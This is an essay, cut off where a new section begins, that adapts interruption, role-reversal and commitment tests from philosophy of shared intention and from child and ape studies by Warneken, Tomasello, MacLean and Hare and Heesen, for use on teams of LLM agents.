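# Behavioural tests for shared intention in teams of AI agents

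## What a shared intention is and what can look like one

Two or more agents have a shared intention when they intend to do something together and each does its part because it is part of what they do together. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about what a shared intention consists of. Developmental and comparative psychologists have used the idea to ask how the cooperation of young children differs from that of other apes, and the same question now arises for teams of AI agents. A shared intention requires more than social coordination, which happens whenever an agent adjusts its actions to another's. For example, two strangers who sidestep each other in a doorway coordinate without intending to do anything together.

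Suppose two agents, an analyst and a writer, produce a report on a town's water supply. The analyst compiles the figures and the writer writes the text. In one version, they are producing the report together. Each wants the two of them to produce it, and does its half as part of that joint work. In the other version, an editor has given each agent its half as a separate job and will join the halves later. The analyst wants correct figures and the writer wants a finished text. The writer still asks the analyst for a table the text needs, and the analyst still renames a column when the writer complains. The report and the messages between the agents may be identical in both versions.

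Agents that share an intention differ from agents doing separate jobs in what each is trying to achieve and how it regards the other's part of the work. An analyst who is producing a report with a writer has failed if the text never appears, however good the figures are, whereas an analyst whose only job is the figures has succeeded and can leave the missing text to the editor. Agents in the two cases should therefore behave differently when something goes wrong, and a log of a smooth run is poor evidence for either.

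The philosopher John Searle has a similar example, which Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes at length. People are sitting in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. On another day the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, and only then are they doing something together. Searle concludes that the difference must be internal, a matter of what each person intends. Some philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe disagree, because they understand intention primarily through intentional action and not as a state of mind behind it.

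### The main accounts

Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay that dates from 1990, calls collective intentional behaviour primitive, meaning that no sum of individual intentions amounts to it. The dancer's own intention to run derives from a we-intention, an intention of the form "we are doing this", just as a football player blocks an opponent as part of the team's pass play. The we-intention is nevertheless in one individual's mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, a man can we-intend to push a stalled car with somebody who is only stretching his calves against it, or with nobody at all if he is hallucinating.

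Searle argues for irreducibility with a counterexample. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed that a member of a group has the right sort of intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagines a business school class that has learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his own interests, and expects the others to do the same. The graduates seem to meet the conditions, but they are not helping humanity together. Mutual knowledge is therefore not enough in the case of the water report. The analyst and the writer may each know that their halves will add up to a report, and know that the other knows it, and still be doing two separate jobs.

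Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions will do, provided that they connect in the right way. He treats an intention as a partial plan, which an agent fills in over time and which rules out whatever conflicts with it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention to travel to Boston out of five parts:

- Each traveller intends that the two of them travel there together.
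- Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention. Nobody who plans to throw the other into the trunk of a car meets this condition.
- Each intends that their sub-plans mesh and that each respond to the other on the way. Two people who both mean to paint a house, one green all over and the other purple all over, fail here.
- Each intention persists, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
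- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

*A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three marks of shared cooperative activity that Bratman named in his 1992 paper: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Responsiveness alone is weak evidence, since pedestrians on a crowded pavement respond to one another all the time without walking together. In the 2022 version, mutual support follows from plain rationality. If one traveller intends that both get to Boston and knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, helping with it is a means to what he already intends.

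Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so a test for these particular intentions might miss agents that act together through other psychological mechanisms. He also allows that most of the content can be tacit, a set of dispositions to track the partner and to be annoyed with oneself for letting the partner down. This makes the account easier to test through behaviour than its five clauses suggest.

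Margaret Gilbert starts from what people who act together may demand of each other. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) gives the example of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank when José stops. Marta is in a position to ask him why, demand that he walk on and rebuke him, which a bystander is not obviously in a position to do. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. Gilbert explains both reactions by a joint commitment, which gives each partner a claim on the other to carry on until they reach the goal or both agree to stop. In the basic case, the partners create the commitment by openly expressing to each other their readiness for it, and neither can then cancel it alone. Background understandings can loosen the commitment. For example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks along with him on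 the understanding that they do so as long as it suits them both, so she may stop when she likes.

According to Gilbert, Marta and José may be walking to the bank together even though each privately plans to wreck the walk, Marta by picking a quarrel and José by complaining about his knee. Getting to the bank is their collective goal, even though neither has it as a personal goal. On Bratman's account, they share no intention because neither intends that they get there.

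Bratman and Gilbert also disagree about obligation. Bratman accepts that people who act together often have obligations to one another, but he doesn't think acting together consists partly in having them. He asks what would ground an obligation when the activity is trivial or immoral, or when one partner has coerced or deceived the other. He thinks members of a string quartet who disclaim every obligation could still play their parts by responding to one another. Gilbert replies that these obligations are of a special, non-moral kind and hold even between a coerced partner and the one who coerced her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many find Gilbert's ban on leaving unilaterally too strong, and some would keep her insight but allow a partner to withdraw from the commitment alone.

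In *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that only humans are biologically adapted for activities with shared goals and socially coordinated plans of action. In their reading of the evidence at the time, great apes understood the basics of other agents' intentional actions but did not take part in such activities. On their account, humans also have a motivation to share goals and experiences with others, and perhaps a special way of representing the interaction. Partners have a joint goal, on this approach, when each wants both the outcome and for them to bring it about together.

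Tomasello and colleagues describe a simple check of one person's goal. A child walks towards a closed box with new scissors in her hand, and somebody opens the box before she gets there. She will be happy if she only wanted it open, but not if she wanted to cut it open herself. The same check can be applied to a joint goal by giving the analyst and the writer a finished water report from elsewhere and seeing whether either objects.

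According to the entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, partners with a joint goal each have their own role, which they must coordinate with the other's. The roles depend on each other, and a partner who understands this should know something about both. The entry also discusses Gilbert's point about rebuke. Partners who have made a joint commitment, even with just a "Want to?" and a "Sure", may rebuke each other for playing a role badly or dividing the rewards unfairly.

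### What should happen when a partner stops

Suppose the writer stops halfway through the text. On Bratman's account, the analyst's response should depend on why. If the writer still intends to produce the report but is stuck, the analyst has reason to find out what is wrong and help. If the writer has given up the intention, the analyst's own intention should lapse too, other things equal. The analyst might look for another writer or another job, and need not feel wronged unless the two had exchanged promises or something like them. One can object that this makes shared intentions rather fragile, since people can drop individual intentions at will and nothing in the five conditions gives the analyst a say in whether the writer drops this one.

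On Gilbert's account, the analyst has a say in whether the writer leaves. The analyst may demand an explanation, and a writer who wants to leave should ask for release. A writer who cannot go on need only say so, and the analyst should simply acknowledge it. But Gilbert distinguishes having the standing to protest from actually protesting. Marta may say nothing, and she may be wiser to ask José first whether anything is the matter. So a protest or a request for release is some evidence for a joint commitment, and silence is only weak evidence against one.

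The proposal of Tomasello and colleagues points to re-engagement, in which an agent addresses a partner that has stopped and tries to get it to resume its part. On this proposal, the analyst has a reason to try this even if it could write the text itself, because finishing alone is not what it wanted. Developmental psychologists have built experiments with children and apes around that expectation. Searle's account predicts the least, because it describes what goes on in the analyst but does not specify how the two agents must relate. Presumably an analyst that compiles figures as part of producing a report with its partner should notice that the figures now serve less of a purpose, but the account leaves open what it does next.

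A partner who is stuck but still willing does not distinguish the accounts, because helping or re-engaging that partner fits all of them. The accounts differ when a partner openly quits. Gilbert's account gives the analyst a grievance in that case, whereas Bratman's does so only if there was a promise. They also differ when the subject can finish the task alone. Bratman suggests that each partner's intention might depend on the other's because going alone is no fun, because each needs the other's help, or because they have obligations to each other. An analyst whose intention depends on needing the writer's help will stop calling on the writer once it can manage alone, but it may have shared an intention until then. Evidence that the analyst needed the writer therefore cannot show that a shared intention was absent.

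In many tests, the partner who stops is a programmed partner, controlled by the experimenter and following a script that includes the stop. Such a partner does not intend the joint activity, so the pair fails Bratman's conditions whatever the subject does. The test can show at most that the subject keeps up its own side. Searle's we-intention suits these tests best, because one individual can have it without a real partner.

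### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop that lets it send messages, use tools and act over many steps. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and conversation history, and the analyst and the writer may well be two instances of the same model. At any step, an instance can read only its context, the text that includes its instructions and what has happened so far. Anything that must outlast the context has to be saved in external memory, meaning files or records outside the context that the agent can write to and read later. If the writer's instance ends and a new one takes over, the new one will have information about an agreement with the analyst only if its instructions, a message or a file mention it. Whether AI systems have intentions at all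 is disputed, but an experimenter can consider other explanations for an agent's behaviour without settling that question.

### Rival explanations

An agent can keep working beside a partner, or call a partner back, for reasons that involve no shared intention. Five of these reasons matter for the tests.

*Parallel individual goals* can look like a shared intention. In Searle's example, two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, with Jones stirring while Smith pours. Ludwig points out that Jones may simply have noticed Smith pouring and started to stir. Even if each intends the sauce to get mixed, they may not share an intention, because each may think he is taking advantage of what the other happens to be doing. The same is true in the version of the water report example with the editor, where the analyst finishes the figures but has no reason to care if the writer falls silent.

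On the *social tool explanation*, the agent cares whether its partner continues because it needs the partner for a goal of its own. An analyst that gets credit only for a complete report will urge the writer on as insistently as a committed partner would. A person whose lift has stopped presses the button again for the same kind of reason, without treating the lift as a colleague. This explanation is the closest of the five to real shared intention, because mutual need is also one of the grounds on which Bratman lets partners' intentions depend on each other.

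A learned routine can look like a shared intention. An agent may have learned a sequence of moves through practice, including what to do when its partner pauses, without understanding what the partner is trying to do. A child who has rolled a ball back and forth a hundred times may hold out her hands out of habit when it doesn't come back. Language models have ample opportunity to learn such a routine, because their training text is full of polite reminders to people who have not replied.

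General helpfulness can look like a shared intention. An analyst that helps whoever is stuck would offer to help the writer, but it would do the same for a stranger working on something else. Bratman mentions general pressures to be helpful and courteous, which accompany shared activity but are not part of its structure.

Obedience to an instruction to cooperate can look like a shared intention. An LLM agent's context often contains a line telling it to work with the other agent until the task is complete. An agent that calls its partner back to the task may only be obeying its user, in which case it answers to the user and owes the partner nothing. An order can also coexist with a shared intention. Colleagues whom a manager has put on the same job often come to do it together, and Gilbert allows that one person's decision can jointly commit a group if its members have openly accepted that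 procedure beforehand. Obedience is a rival explanation only to the extent that the instruction accounts for the behaviour without a tie between the partners.

Three kinds of test can help exclude these rival explanations. In an interruption test, the subject's partner stops at a planned moment and the experimenter records how the subject responds. In a role-reversal test, the partners swap roles, which shows whether each has understood the other's role. A commitment test gives one partner a reason to leave, such as a more attractive task, and the experimenter records whether it stays, asks to be released or leaves without asking. The table lists the conditions under which each test can exclude each explanation.

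| Rival explanation | Interruption | Role reversal | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel individual goals | Yes, if the subject calls the partner back although its own part can go ahead | Partly: knowing the partner's part shows attention to it, which is less than a joint goal | Yes, if the subject stays on after finishing its own part |
| Social tool explanation | Only if the subject could finish without the partner | No: a user may know very well how a tool works | Yes, if the subject stays on after getting what it wanted for itself |
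| Learned routine | Only if the stop is of a kind new to the subject | Yes, if the subject has had no practice in the other part | Partly: a stock phrase for taking leave can look like a request for release |
| General helpfulness | No, unless the subject ignores an equally stuck agent who is not its partner | No | Yes, if the subject treats an agent with whom it has an agreement differently from one with whom it has none |
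| Obedience to an instruction to cooperate | No | No | No, unless the instructions leave cooperation open |

In its basic form, the interruption test rules out only parallel individual goals. Whether it rules out other explanations depends on what the experimenter adds. In children and animals, role reversal is the best single test of whether the partners are just following a learned routine. It is weaker evidence when the partners are two instances of one model, because each could probably have done the other's part before they worked together.

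More than one row can apply to the same subject. A subject might answer interruptions out of helpfulness and turn down a better offer out of obedience, and so pass two tests that each exclude a different rival. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary the conditions within a single test, using the same subjects. Obedience needs the most care because one sentence of instructions can cover interruptions, exchanges of role and better offers. To exclude it, the experimenter has to change the instructions, for instance by giving each agent its task without mentioning cooperation and leaving any agreement to the agents.

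## How children and apes respond when a partner stops

The interruption test began with infants' games. In 1987, Ross and Lollis had adults play simple turn-taking games, such as beating a drum, with children aged 9 to 18 months. The adults stopped at a moment fixed in advance. From about 13 months, the children tended to vocalise more when the adult stopped, and they sometimes took her turn. Older children were more likely to hand her the toy. Ross and Lollis concluded that the children understood the games as cooperative and the roles as reciprocal.

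Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, thought this conclusion was premature. The children already knew most of the games, so their noises might only have expressed frustration that a routine had broken down. A child who took the adult's turn might have been imitating her or trying to play alone. Ross and Lollis had not coded what the child wanted the adult to do. Warneken and his co-authors kept the planned stop but used new tasks and coded each response by what the child seemed to want.

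### The test step by step

The 2006 experiment had four tasks, each of which needed two people acting at the same time.

- In the elevator task, a toy sat inside a cylinder that moved up and down. One partner had to push the cylinder up from below and hold it there while the other reached in from the opposite side. Transparent screens kept anybody from doing both.
- In the tube-with-handles task, a toy was inside a tube 110 cm long that opened only when two people pulled at both ends. A child could not reach both handles.
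- In the double-tube game, one partner sent a wooden block down one of two sloping tubes and the other caught it at the bottom in a tin can, which rattled.
- In the trampoline game, the partners held opposite sides of a cloth-covered ring and made a block bounce on it. The ring had joints and collapsed if only one person held it.

The elevator and the tube with handles are problem-solving tasks in which the partners try to get a toy out. The double tube and the trampoline are social games, played only for the sake of playing. The partners have complementary roles in the elevator and the double tube, and parallel roles in the tube with handles and the trampoline. Using all four tasks makes a result less likely to depend on one toy or one kind of cooperation.

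Each task ran in the same order:

1. Two experimenters showed the child how the task worked, and repeated the demonstration up to twice if the child did not manage it.
2. The child did the task with one of the experimenters, a man, in two normal trials. He invited the child to join in mainly by looking back and forth between the child and the apparatus.
3. In the third and fourth trials, he stopped as soon as the child was engaged. For example, he let the cylinder drop just as the child reached for the toy, or let go of his handle and put his hands on the floor. For 15 seconds he looked at the child but did not respond to anything the child did.
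4. He then took up his part again. If the child had wandered off, he repeated the invitation.

The experimenters tested 32 children, half aged 18 months and half aged 24 months, in two sessions about three days apart. Each child could face at most 16 interruptions. Children faced a task's interruptions only if they had succeeded in its normal trials, so the man always had some joint activity to break off. The children faced 249 interruptions in all, between 2 and 14 each. The elevator, the most popular task, accounted for more than two fifths of them.

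Coders gave each interruption one of four codes, based on what the child did for most of the 15 seconds. The table shows the average share of the children's interruptions that received each code, and the counts for three chimpanzees that Warneken and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Code | Behaviour | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaves the apparatus, or plays with it without pursuing the task | 23% | 17% | 8 of 22 |
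| Individual attempt | Tries to get the object or continue the game alone | 29% | 22% | 11 of 22 |
| Waiting | Stays in place, ready to do its part | 26% | 22% | 3 of 22 |
| Re-engagement | Stays ready and also tries to bring the partner back | 22% | 38% | 0 of 22 |

In only a minority of interruptions did the children mainly try to bring the man back. The share rose from 22% among the younger children to 38% among the older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 16 younger children and 14 of the 16 older ones responded mainly in this way at least once.

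The researchers also recorded communicative acts second by second. They counted gestures towards the apparatus, words about the task or the partner, and cases where the child moved the apparatus towards the man or pushed him towards it. On this more lenient measure, children communicated in 60% of interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months, and every child did so at least once. The often-repeated finding that all the children tried to re-engage their partner comes from this measure. A single pointing gesture is enough, so a child who pointed at the cylinder for a second and then spent the rest of the time trying to get the toy alone would count as communicating, even though her main behaviour was an individual attempt.

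The content of the children's communication is more informative than its frequency. In the tube-with-handles task, they often kept hold of their own handle and pushed the other end towards the man. In the elevator task, they pointed at the opening while looking at him, and some of the older ones told him to lift it. Unlike a cry of frustration, these acts refer to the man's part in the task. The children were also unlikely to be repeating a learned routine, since the tasks were new and most children who succeeded did so after one demonstration.

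Warneken and his co-authors also argue that children who only wanted the toy should at first have tried to get it alone, and they say the children didn't do this. Their figures don't support that claim very well. At 18 months, individual attempts were slightly more common than re-engagement, although the differences between the four codes were not significant.

The children may also have done well because their partner was an adult. Brownell and Carriger had earlier watched pairs of toddlers solve problems together, and found that children under 30 months almost never gestured or gave a command when the cooperation broke down. An adult who has been reliable for two trials is worth calling back, so a child's poor response to another toddler may be due to the partner as much as to the child.

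The three chimpanzees were between 33 and 51 months old and had been raised by humans. Their partner was a caretaker who saw them every day and often fed them. The experimenters used food instead of toys and replaced the elevator with a trapdoor that one partner lifted while the other reached through a hole. All three chimpanzees took food through the hole when the caretaker lifted the door, and two also lifted it for her. None showed interest in the trampoline. Two played a version of the double-tube game, but they caught the falling bell in their hands and never used the can. When the caretaker stopped, the chimpanzees left, tried the task alone or occasionally waited. The coders saw no communicative act in any of the 22 interruptions, but they could not reliably judge where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed subtler signals.

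### Why calling the partner back is not enough

In the elevator task, a child can't get the toy unless the man pushes the cylinder up. If he stops, a child who wants only the toy would point at the cylinder and tell him to lift it, and so would a child who wants the two of them to get the toy out together. All four tasks have this problem, because each was built so that nobody could do it alone. The child may therefore be using the man only as a means of getting the toy, which is the social tool explanation.

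Warneken and colleagues concede that this possibility "cannot be fully ruled out" and offer three replies. One is that even a child who uses the man as a tool must understand that each part of the task depends on the other. That is true, but anyone who uses a tool well also has this kind of knowledge of how the task works.

After getting a toy out, 30 of the 32 children tried at least once to put it back in the apparatus, so they evidently liked the activity and not just the toy. But a child may like the activity without seeing it as shared, and need her partner only as she needs somebody to push a swing.

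The chimpanzees never tried to call the caretaker back. This is evidence of a difference between them and the children, but it does not tell us what the children wanted. In other studies, the same three chimpanzees gave humans objects, or took a human's hand, when they could not open a container themselves. Since they could use a person as a tool, even the social tool explanation would lead us to expect some attempts to get the caretaker's help when the food was stuck behind a door.

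When the man stopped, he looked at the child and did nothing, giving no sign of whether he was stuck or had lost interest. So the experiment could not show whether the children cared what he intended or only that he had stopped moving.

### Partners who are unwilling, unable or not needed

In *Collaborative partner or social tool*, Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) changed the test by varying why the partner stopped and adding games in which the child did not need her.

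The partner stopped either because something prevented her from continuing (unable) or because she chose to (unwilling). In one game, each player led a toy train up a ramp and let it roll down. The unable partner accidentally knocked her train to the ground and said "Oh, whoops!", whereas the unwilling partner put it in the same place on purpose and said "Well, no". In another game, the players used a sponge to press a lever. A second experimenter took the sponge away while the unable partner was looking at her watch, whereas the unwilling partner put it in the same spot herself. In the elevator task, the unable partner struggled with a toy or a cylinder that was stuck, and the unwilling partner played with it. In both conditions, she then did nothing and looked down at the apparatus without addressing the child.

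The child needed the partner for the elevator and double-tube tasks, but she could physically carry on alone with the trains and the levers. In these last two tasks, each player had her own train and ramp, or her own lever that made a rabbit pop up, and the pair kept time with a short chant.

Each child played all four games, two with an unable partner and two with an unwilling one. One experiment tested 24 children aged 27 months, and the partner stopped for 10 seconds each time. A second tested 24 children aged 21 months, and the stops lasted 15 seconds because younger children in a pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to fetch a fallen object. The coders saw only clips of the interruptions, so they did not know which condition they were watching. They counted it as encouragement when a child offered the partner an object, pointed at her tool or her side of the apparatus while looking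 at her, or urged her on with friendly words.

The table gives the average share of interruptions in which the children encouraged the partner.

| Age | Partner unable | Partner unwilling | Partner needed | Partner not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 39% | 26% | 34% | 31% |
| 21 months | 33% | 19% | 27% | 27% |

The children encouraged the partner more when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling, which suggests that they were not responding only to the fact that she stopped. A defender of the social tool explanation could answer that children who want to use the partner may have learned that helping works on somebody who is stuck but not on somebody who refuses. But such children should encourage the partner mainly when they need her, and the children in the study encouraged her about as often when they did not. Warneken and colleagues conclude that toddlers see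 the other player as a collaborative partner.

The effect of willingness looks real but is not strong. At 27 months, the difference between 39% and 26% only just reached significance, with a p-value of .05. It was clearer for gestures and offers alone, which the children made in 33% of interruptions with an unable partner and 19% with an unwilling one. At 21 months, the researchers used one-tailed tests, which they justified by the result of the first experiment. These tests count a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. With an ordinary two-tailed test, the p-value for the younger children would be about .09. Because of this choice, the paper reports the same statistic, F(1, 23) = 3.47, as a trend with p = .075 for the older children's protests and as a significant result for the younger children's gestures. In the younger group,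 13 children encouraged the unable partner more, 4 encouraged the unwilling partner more and 7 showed no difference. Since the older group leaned the same way, chance seems a rather unlikely explanation, but a larger replication would be welcome.

The claim about need is weaker because it rests on not finding a difference. With 24 children per experiment, a non-significant result is compatible with a fair range of true effects. For the older children, the rates were 34% and 31%, with standard errors of 5 and 6 percentage points. The paper gives no interval for the difference, but a rough calculation that treats the two rates as independent gives a range from 13 points in one direction to 19 in the other. Allowing for the same children having produced both rates might narrow this somewhat. But the difference between the unable and unwilling partners was only 13 points, so the data can't exclude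 an effect of need as large as the effect of intention. At 21 months, the two rates were identical and the uncertainty is about the same. To show that need makes no important difference, an experimenter would have to say beforehand how small a difference counts as unimportant, then test enough children to exclude anything larger.

In the games with trains and rabbits, a child could perform her own action alone, but she could not make two trains roll down together to a chant, which may have been the part she enjoyed. A child who wants that spectacle for herself needs the partner as much as she does in the elevator task. If one accepts the null result, the experiment rules out that children needed the partner to complete their own movements, but they may still have needed the partner for the fun. On Bratman's account, one partner's intention may depend on the other's precisely because acting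 alone is no fun, so a child who needs the partner for this reason might still share an intention.

General helpfulness is a more serious rival explanation, and it predicts both main findings. A helpful child will hand back something a person dropped by accident more readily than something the person put down on purpose, whether or not she needs that person for anything. In three of the four tasks, the child could offer the partner's object back, and doing so counted as encouragement. The experiment had no condition in which the adult was equally stuck but had not been playing with the child. Warneken and his co-authors mention work in which young children helped a peer equally often in collaborative and individual tasks, and a 2009 study by Gräfenhain and others in which the youngest children urged a partner on even without an earlier commitment to play together. They reply to a different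 worry, that the children might have reacted to surface cues such as a falling object. They argue that the cues varied from game to game, so only the partner's willingness or inability was common to all the games. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out general helpfulness, because a helpful bystander can also tell an accident from a refusal.

Protest would be harder to explain as helpfulness. Six of the 27-month-olds protested at least once, and only when the partner was unwilling, rather than unable, to continue. Gilbert's account would suggest roughly this pattern, since a child has a grievance against a partner who quits but not against one who drops her train. But protests occurred in only 6% of interruptions with an unwilling partner, the difference between the conditions was not significant, and only one of the 21-month-olds protested. The researchers say that toddlers rarely protest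 to an unfamiliar adult, so their set-up was poorly suited to measuring protest.

Overall, partners who are stuck receive more encouragement than partners who have quit. This fits Bratman's expectation that one partner's intention lapses when the other's does, so scoring the lower rate for unwilling partners as a failure of shared intention would be wrong. An experimenter who stages only refusals may be testing the situation in which a partner has the least reason to call the other back.

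### The dispute over apes

Three young chimpanzees provide only weak evidence about their species, and the tasks may not have suited them. MacLean and Hare (2013), in *Spontaneous Triadic Engagement in Bonobos (Pan paniscus) and Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, point out that the tasks were fairly complex and designed for human children. The chimpanzees had not been able to explore the apparatus beforehand, and it may have attracted them more than the chance to play. If they were not playing with the caretaker, she did not interrupt a shared game when she stopped. The experiment also included no bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are.

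Chimpanzees do sometimes try to bring a partner back. In experiments from the 1930s and the 1990s, some pulled a reluctant chimpanzee towards the apparatus after a great deal of practice. Warneken and colleagues set these cases aside because the chimpanzees used physical force and did not communicate. But in their own coding, they counted a child who pushed the adult partner towards the apparatus as communicating, and allowed a chimpanzee to re-engage its partner by touch. The practice is a better reason for caution, since a chimpanzee may learn over many trials that moving another chimpanzee to the rope produces food.

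Pika and Zuberbühler reported in 2008 that when a human stopped partway through a game with bonobos and objects, the bonobos tried to get her to continue. They described four such games and suggested that the bonobos might share intentions with their human partners. Without a comparison condition, though, one cannot tell whether a bonobo is trying to restart the game or paying ordinary attention to a person nearby.

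MacLean and Hare tested whether apes that touch a partner who has stopped playing are trying to re-engage him. They first played two games with 14 chimpanzees and 8 bonobos. In one, the experimenter threw a ball to the ape and encouraged the ape to return it. In the other, he poked and tickled the ape with a stick. After a minute he turned sideways, put down the ball or stick and did nothing for 30 seconds. Chimpanzees touched him in 32% of the interruptions of the ball game and 64% of those of the stick game. For bonobos, the figures were 28% and 69%. These touches alone do not show that the apes were trying to re-engage him.

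In their next experiment, they repeated the ball game with 8 chimpanzees and 16 bonobos and added control trials. In these, the experimenter patted and grasped the ape's hands and feet while the ball lay unused beside him, then stopped as he had in the ball game. On average, the chimpanzees touched him in 3.1 of 4 interruptions in the control trials and 2.3 of 4 in the ball game, but this difference was not significant. They touched both him and the ball significantly more often in the control trials. What the apes wanted was evidently not specific to the ball game.

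The control was not quite neutral, because it was itself a game that consisted of touching. An ape that reached for the experimenter afterwards may have been trying to restart the patting. So the experiment shows that a touch is a poor sign that an ape wants to resume a particular activity, but it does not show that the apes had no such wish. MacLean and Hare accept that their evidence leaves open whether apes coordinate such games through shared intentions.

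*Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test. A human and an ape played tug-of-war with a garden hose. Adult apes are much stronger than people, so an ape had to hold back for the game to last. After a few pulls, the human dropped the hose and stood still, either facing the ape or with her back to it. The researchers tested 23 apes: 13 bonobos classed as adults, 5 adult chimpanzees and 5 infant bonobos. They analysed the first 15 seconds of each stop for the chimpanzees and the full 30 seconds for the bonobos.

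On the first trial, 12 of the 18 adult apes (9 of 13 bonobos and 3 of 5 chimpanzees) did something that the researchers coded as a re-engagement attempt. The paper's abstract describes these responses as communicative signals, which is a little misleading because most were actions with the hose, such as handing it back, jerking it through the mesh as in the game or touching the human with it. Only 3 adults used a gesture, a facial expression or a vocalisation on the first trial. Actions with the hose are arguably better evidence, because they refer to the game, as the children's offers of a handle did. But the researchers also counted dropping the hose outside the cage, which an ape might do because it has finished with the hose.

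Over all trials, adult bonobos tried to re-engage their partner in 29 of 52 interruptions (56%) and chimpanzees in 43 of 58 (74%). These rates are much higher than the children's 22% and 38% in the 2006 experiment, but Heesen and colleagues counted any interruption in which the ape made at least one attempt, whereas those figures for the children count re-engagement only where it was the main behaviour. The children's 60% and 64%, which also count single acts, are a fairer comparison, although the games were different.

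None of the five infant bonobos tried to re-engage the human on the first trial. Four did so later, in 10 of 29 interruptions overall, but almost entirely with gestures such as touching, and only one used the hose. Their partner was usually the woman raising them, who was inside the cage with them, so they may have feared that she was leaving. The bonobos were 2.5 to 4.5 years old, about the same age as the three chimpanzees in the 2006 study. Age may therefore explain why those chimpanzees made no attempt, but a species difference is also possible, since nobody tested infant chimpanzees with the hose.

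Heesen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no condition in which the human stood still without a game beforehand, so the apes' behaviour might have been a more general attempt to get the human's attention. MacLean and Hare's control trials give reason to take this possibility seriously. The apes' use of the hose is some evidence against it, since they could have called for attention without the hose. The researchers had also expected the apes to respond more when the human faced them. They found no significant difference in any group, but with so few animals they could easily have missed one. They call re-engagement a necessary but not a sufficient condition of joint commitment, and mention a study that found re-engagement in dogs, which suggests that the behaviour is not confined to humans and their closest relatives.

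### Preference or commitment

Other studies look at apes interacting with other apes. Genty and others described seven cases of bonobos coordinating their social activities. In one, two captive bonobos that were grooming each other went to investigate a noise, then came back and resumed with the same roles and even the same body parts, using gaze and gestures to get started again. Heesen and others then interrupted bonobos experimentally, by calling one animal's name or by making noises that suggested food was coming. Bonobos interrupted while grooming each other were more likely to resume than bonobos interrupted while grooming or playing alone. Heesen and others also report in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (2021) that some bonobos communicated with their partner before they broke off. They did this more with partners of higher rank and with partners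 to whom they were less closely bonded. The researchers note that people would call such behaviour polite among humans.

Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, replies that these results may reflect preference rather than commitment. A bonobo that returns to its grooming partner may simply prefer being groomed to sitting alone. He asks for a stricter comparison, like those researchers have used with children, between two social activities, only one of which began with an explicit agreement. He also looks for signs that the animal feels bound to its partner, such as protesting, taking leave before it goes, or staying on to its own disadvantage.

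The reply is a strong objection to the grooming experiment, which compared social activities with solitary ones. Experiments by MacLean and Hare independently support the reply. They put two identical objects in an enclosure, and a human played with one. Of the time they spent near either object, young chimpanzees spent 70% near the human's, and bonobos 66%. The apes liked playing with a human before there was any joint activity to interrupt. They showed this preference much less with one another. Pairs of apes given three ropes spent only 5% of their time with the ropes on the same one.

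The preference explanation accounts less well for a bonobo's signals to its partner before it breaks off, particularly if they depend on who the partner is. An animal that merely prefers grooming to solitude has no obvious reason to signal before leaving, although it may have reason to placate a higher-ranking partner. Heesen, Genty and colleagues (2017) had already argued in *Social play as joint action* that researchers should study how animals enter and leave joint activities as well as how they respond to interruptions. People usually make sure that both are ready before they start an activity, and that both are willing to end it before they stop. Similar behaviour in an animal is evidence that a test of re-engagement alone would miss.

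Tomasello's argument also applies to the children's interruption tests, including those he co-authored. A toddler who pushes a handle towards the man may just like the game, and the children who kept putting the toys back obviously did. Heesen and colleagues say that researchers should be equally cautious about children and apes. Later studies have tested older children's commitment in other ways, such as by giving them a reason to leave, but researchers can't tell from a response to an interruption alone whether a child feels bound to her partner or is just enjoying herself.

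Ruling out a joint commitment does not rule out a joint goal. Someone who likes playing tennis with a friend may want the two of them to finish the match without feeling that either owes it to the other. A bonobo that prefers grooming with a partner could have a similar joint goal, or it could want only to be groomed. An experimenter has to vary whether the ape needs the partner to separate these possibilities, as the 2012 study did with children. Tomasello wrote in 2022 that nobody had done that experiment with great apes.

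Comparing unwilling partners with unable ones would also help, as MacLean and Hare recommend and Heesen's group does too. Heesen's group had planned two more tug-of-war conditions, one with a clumsy partner who did not know how to play and one with a partner distracted by somebody else. They dropped both because they could not stage them consistently or often enough. The hose could not be used to vary whether the ape needs its partner, since an ape cannot play tug-of-war alone. That experiment requires a game like the trains or the rabbits, which an ape can continue without its partner but would still want to play.

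## Fitting the tests to agents without bodies or lasting goals

A child in an interruption test is clearly a single subject who remembers the previous trial, shows what she is attending to with her eyes and hands, and wants to play. Evaluators cannot assume any of this about LLM agents, so they have to decide what counts as the subject, where to store the joint goal, which actions will stand in for looks and gestures, and what the agent has to gain from the task.

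### Choosing the subject

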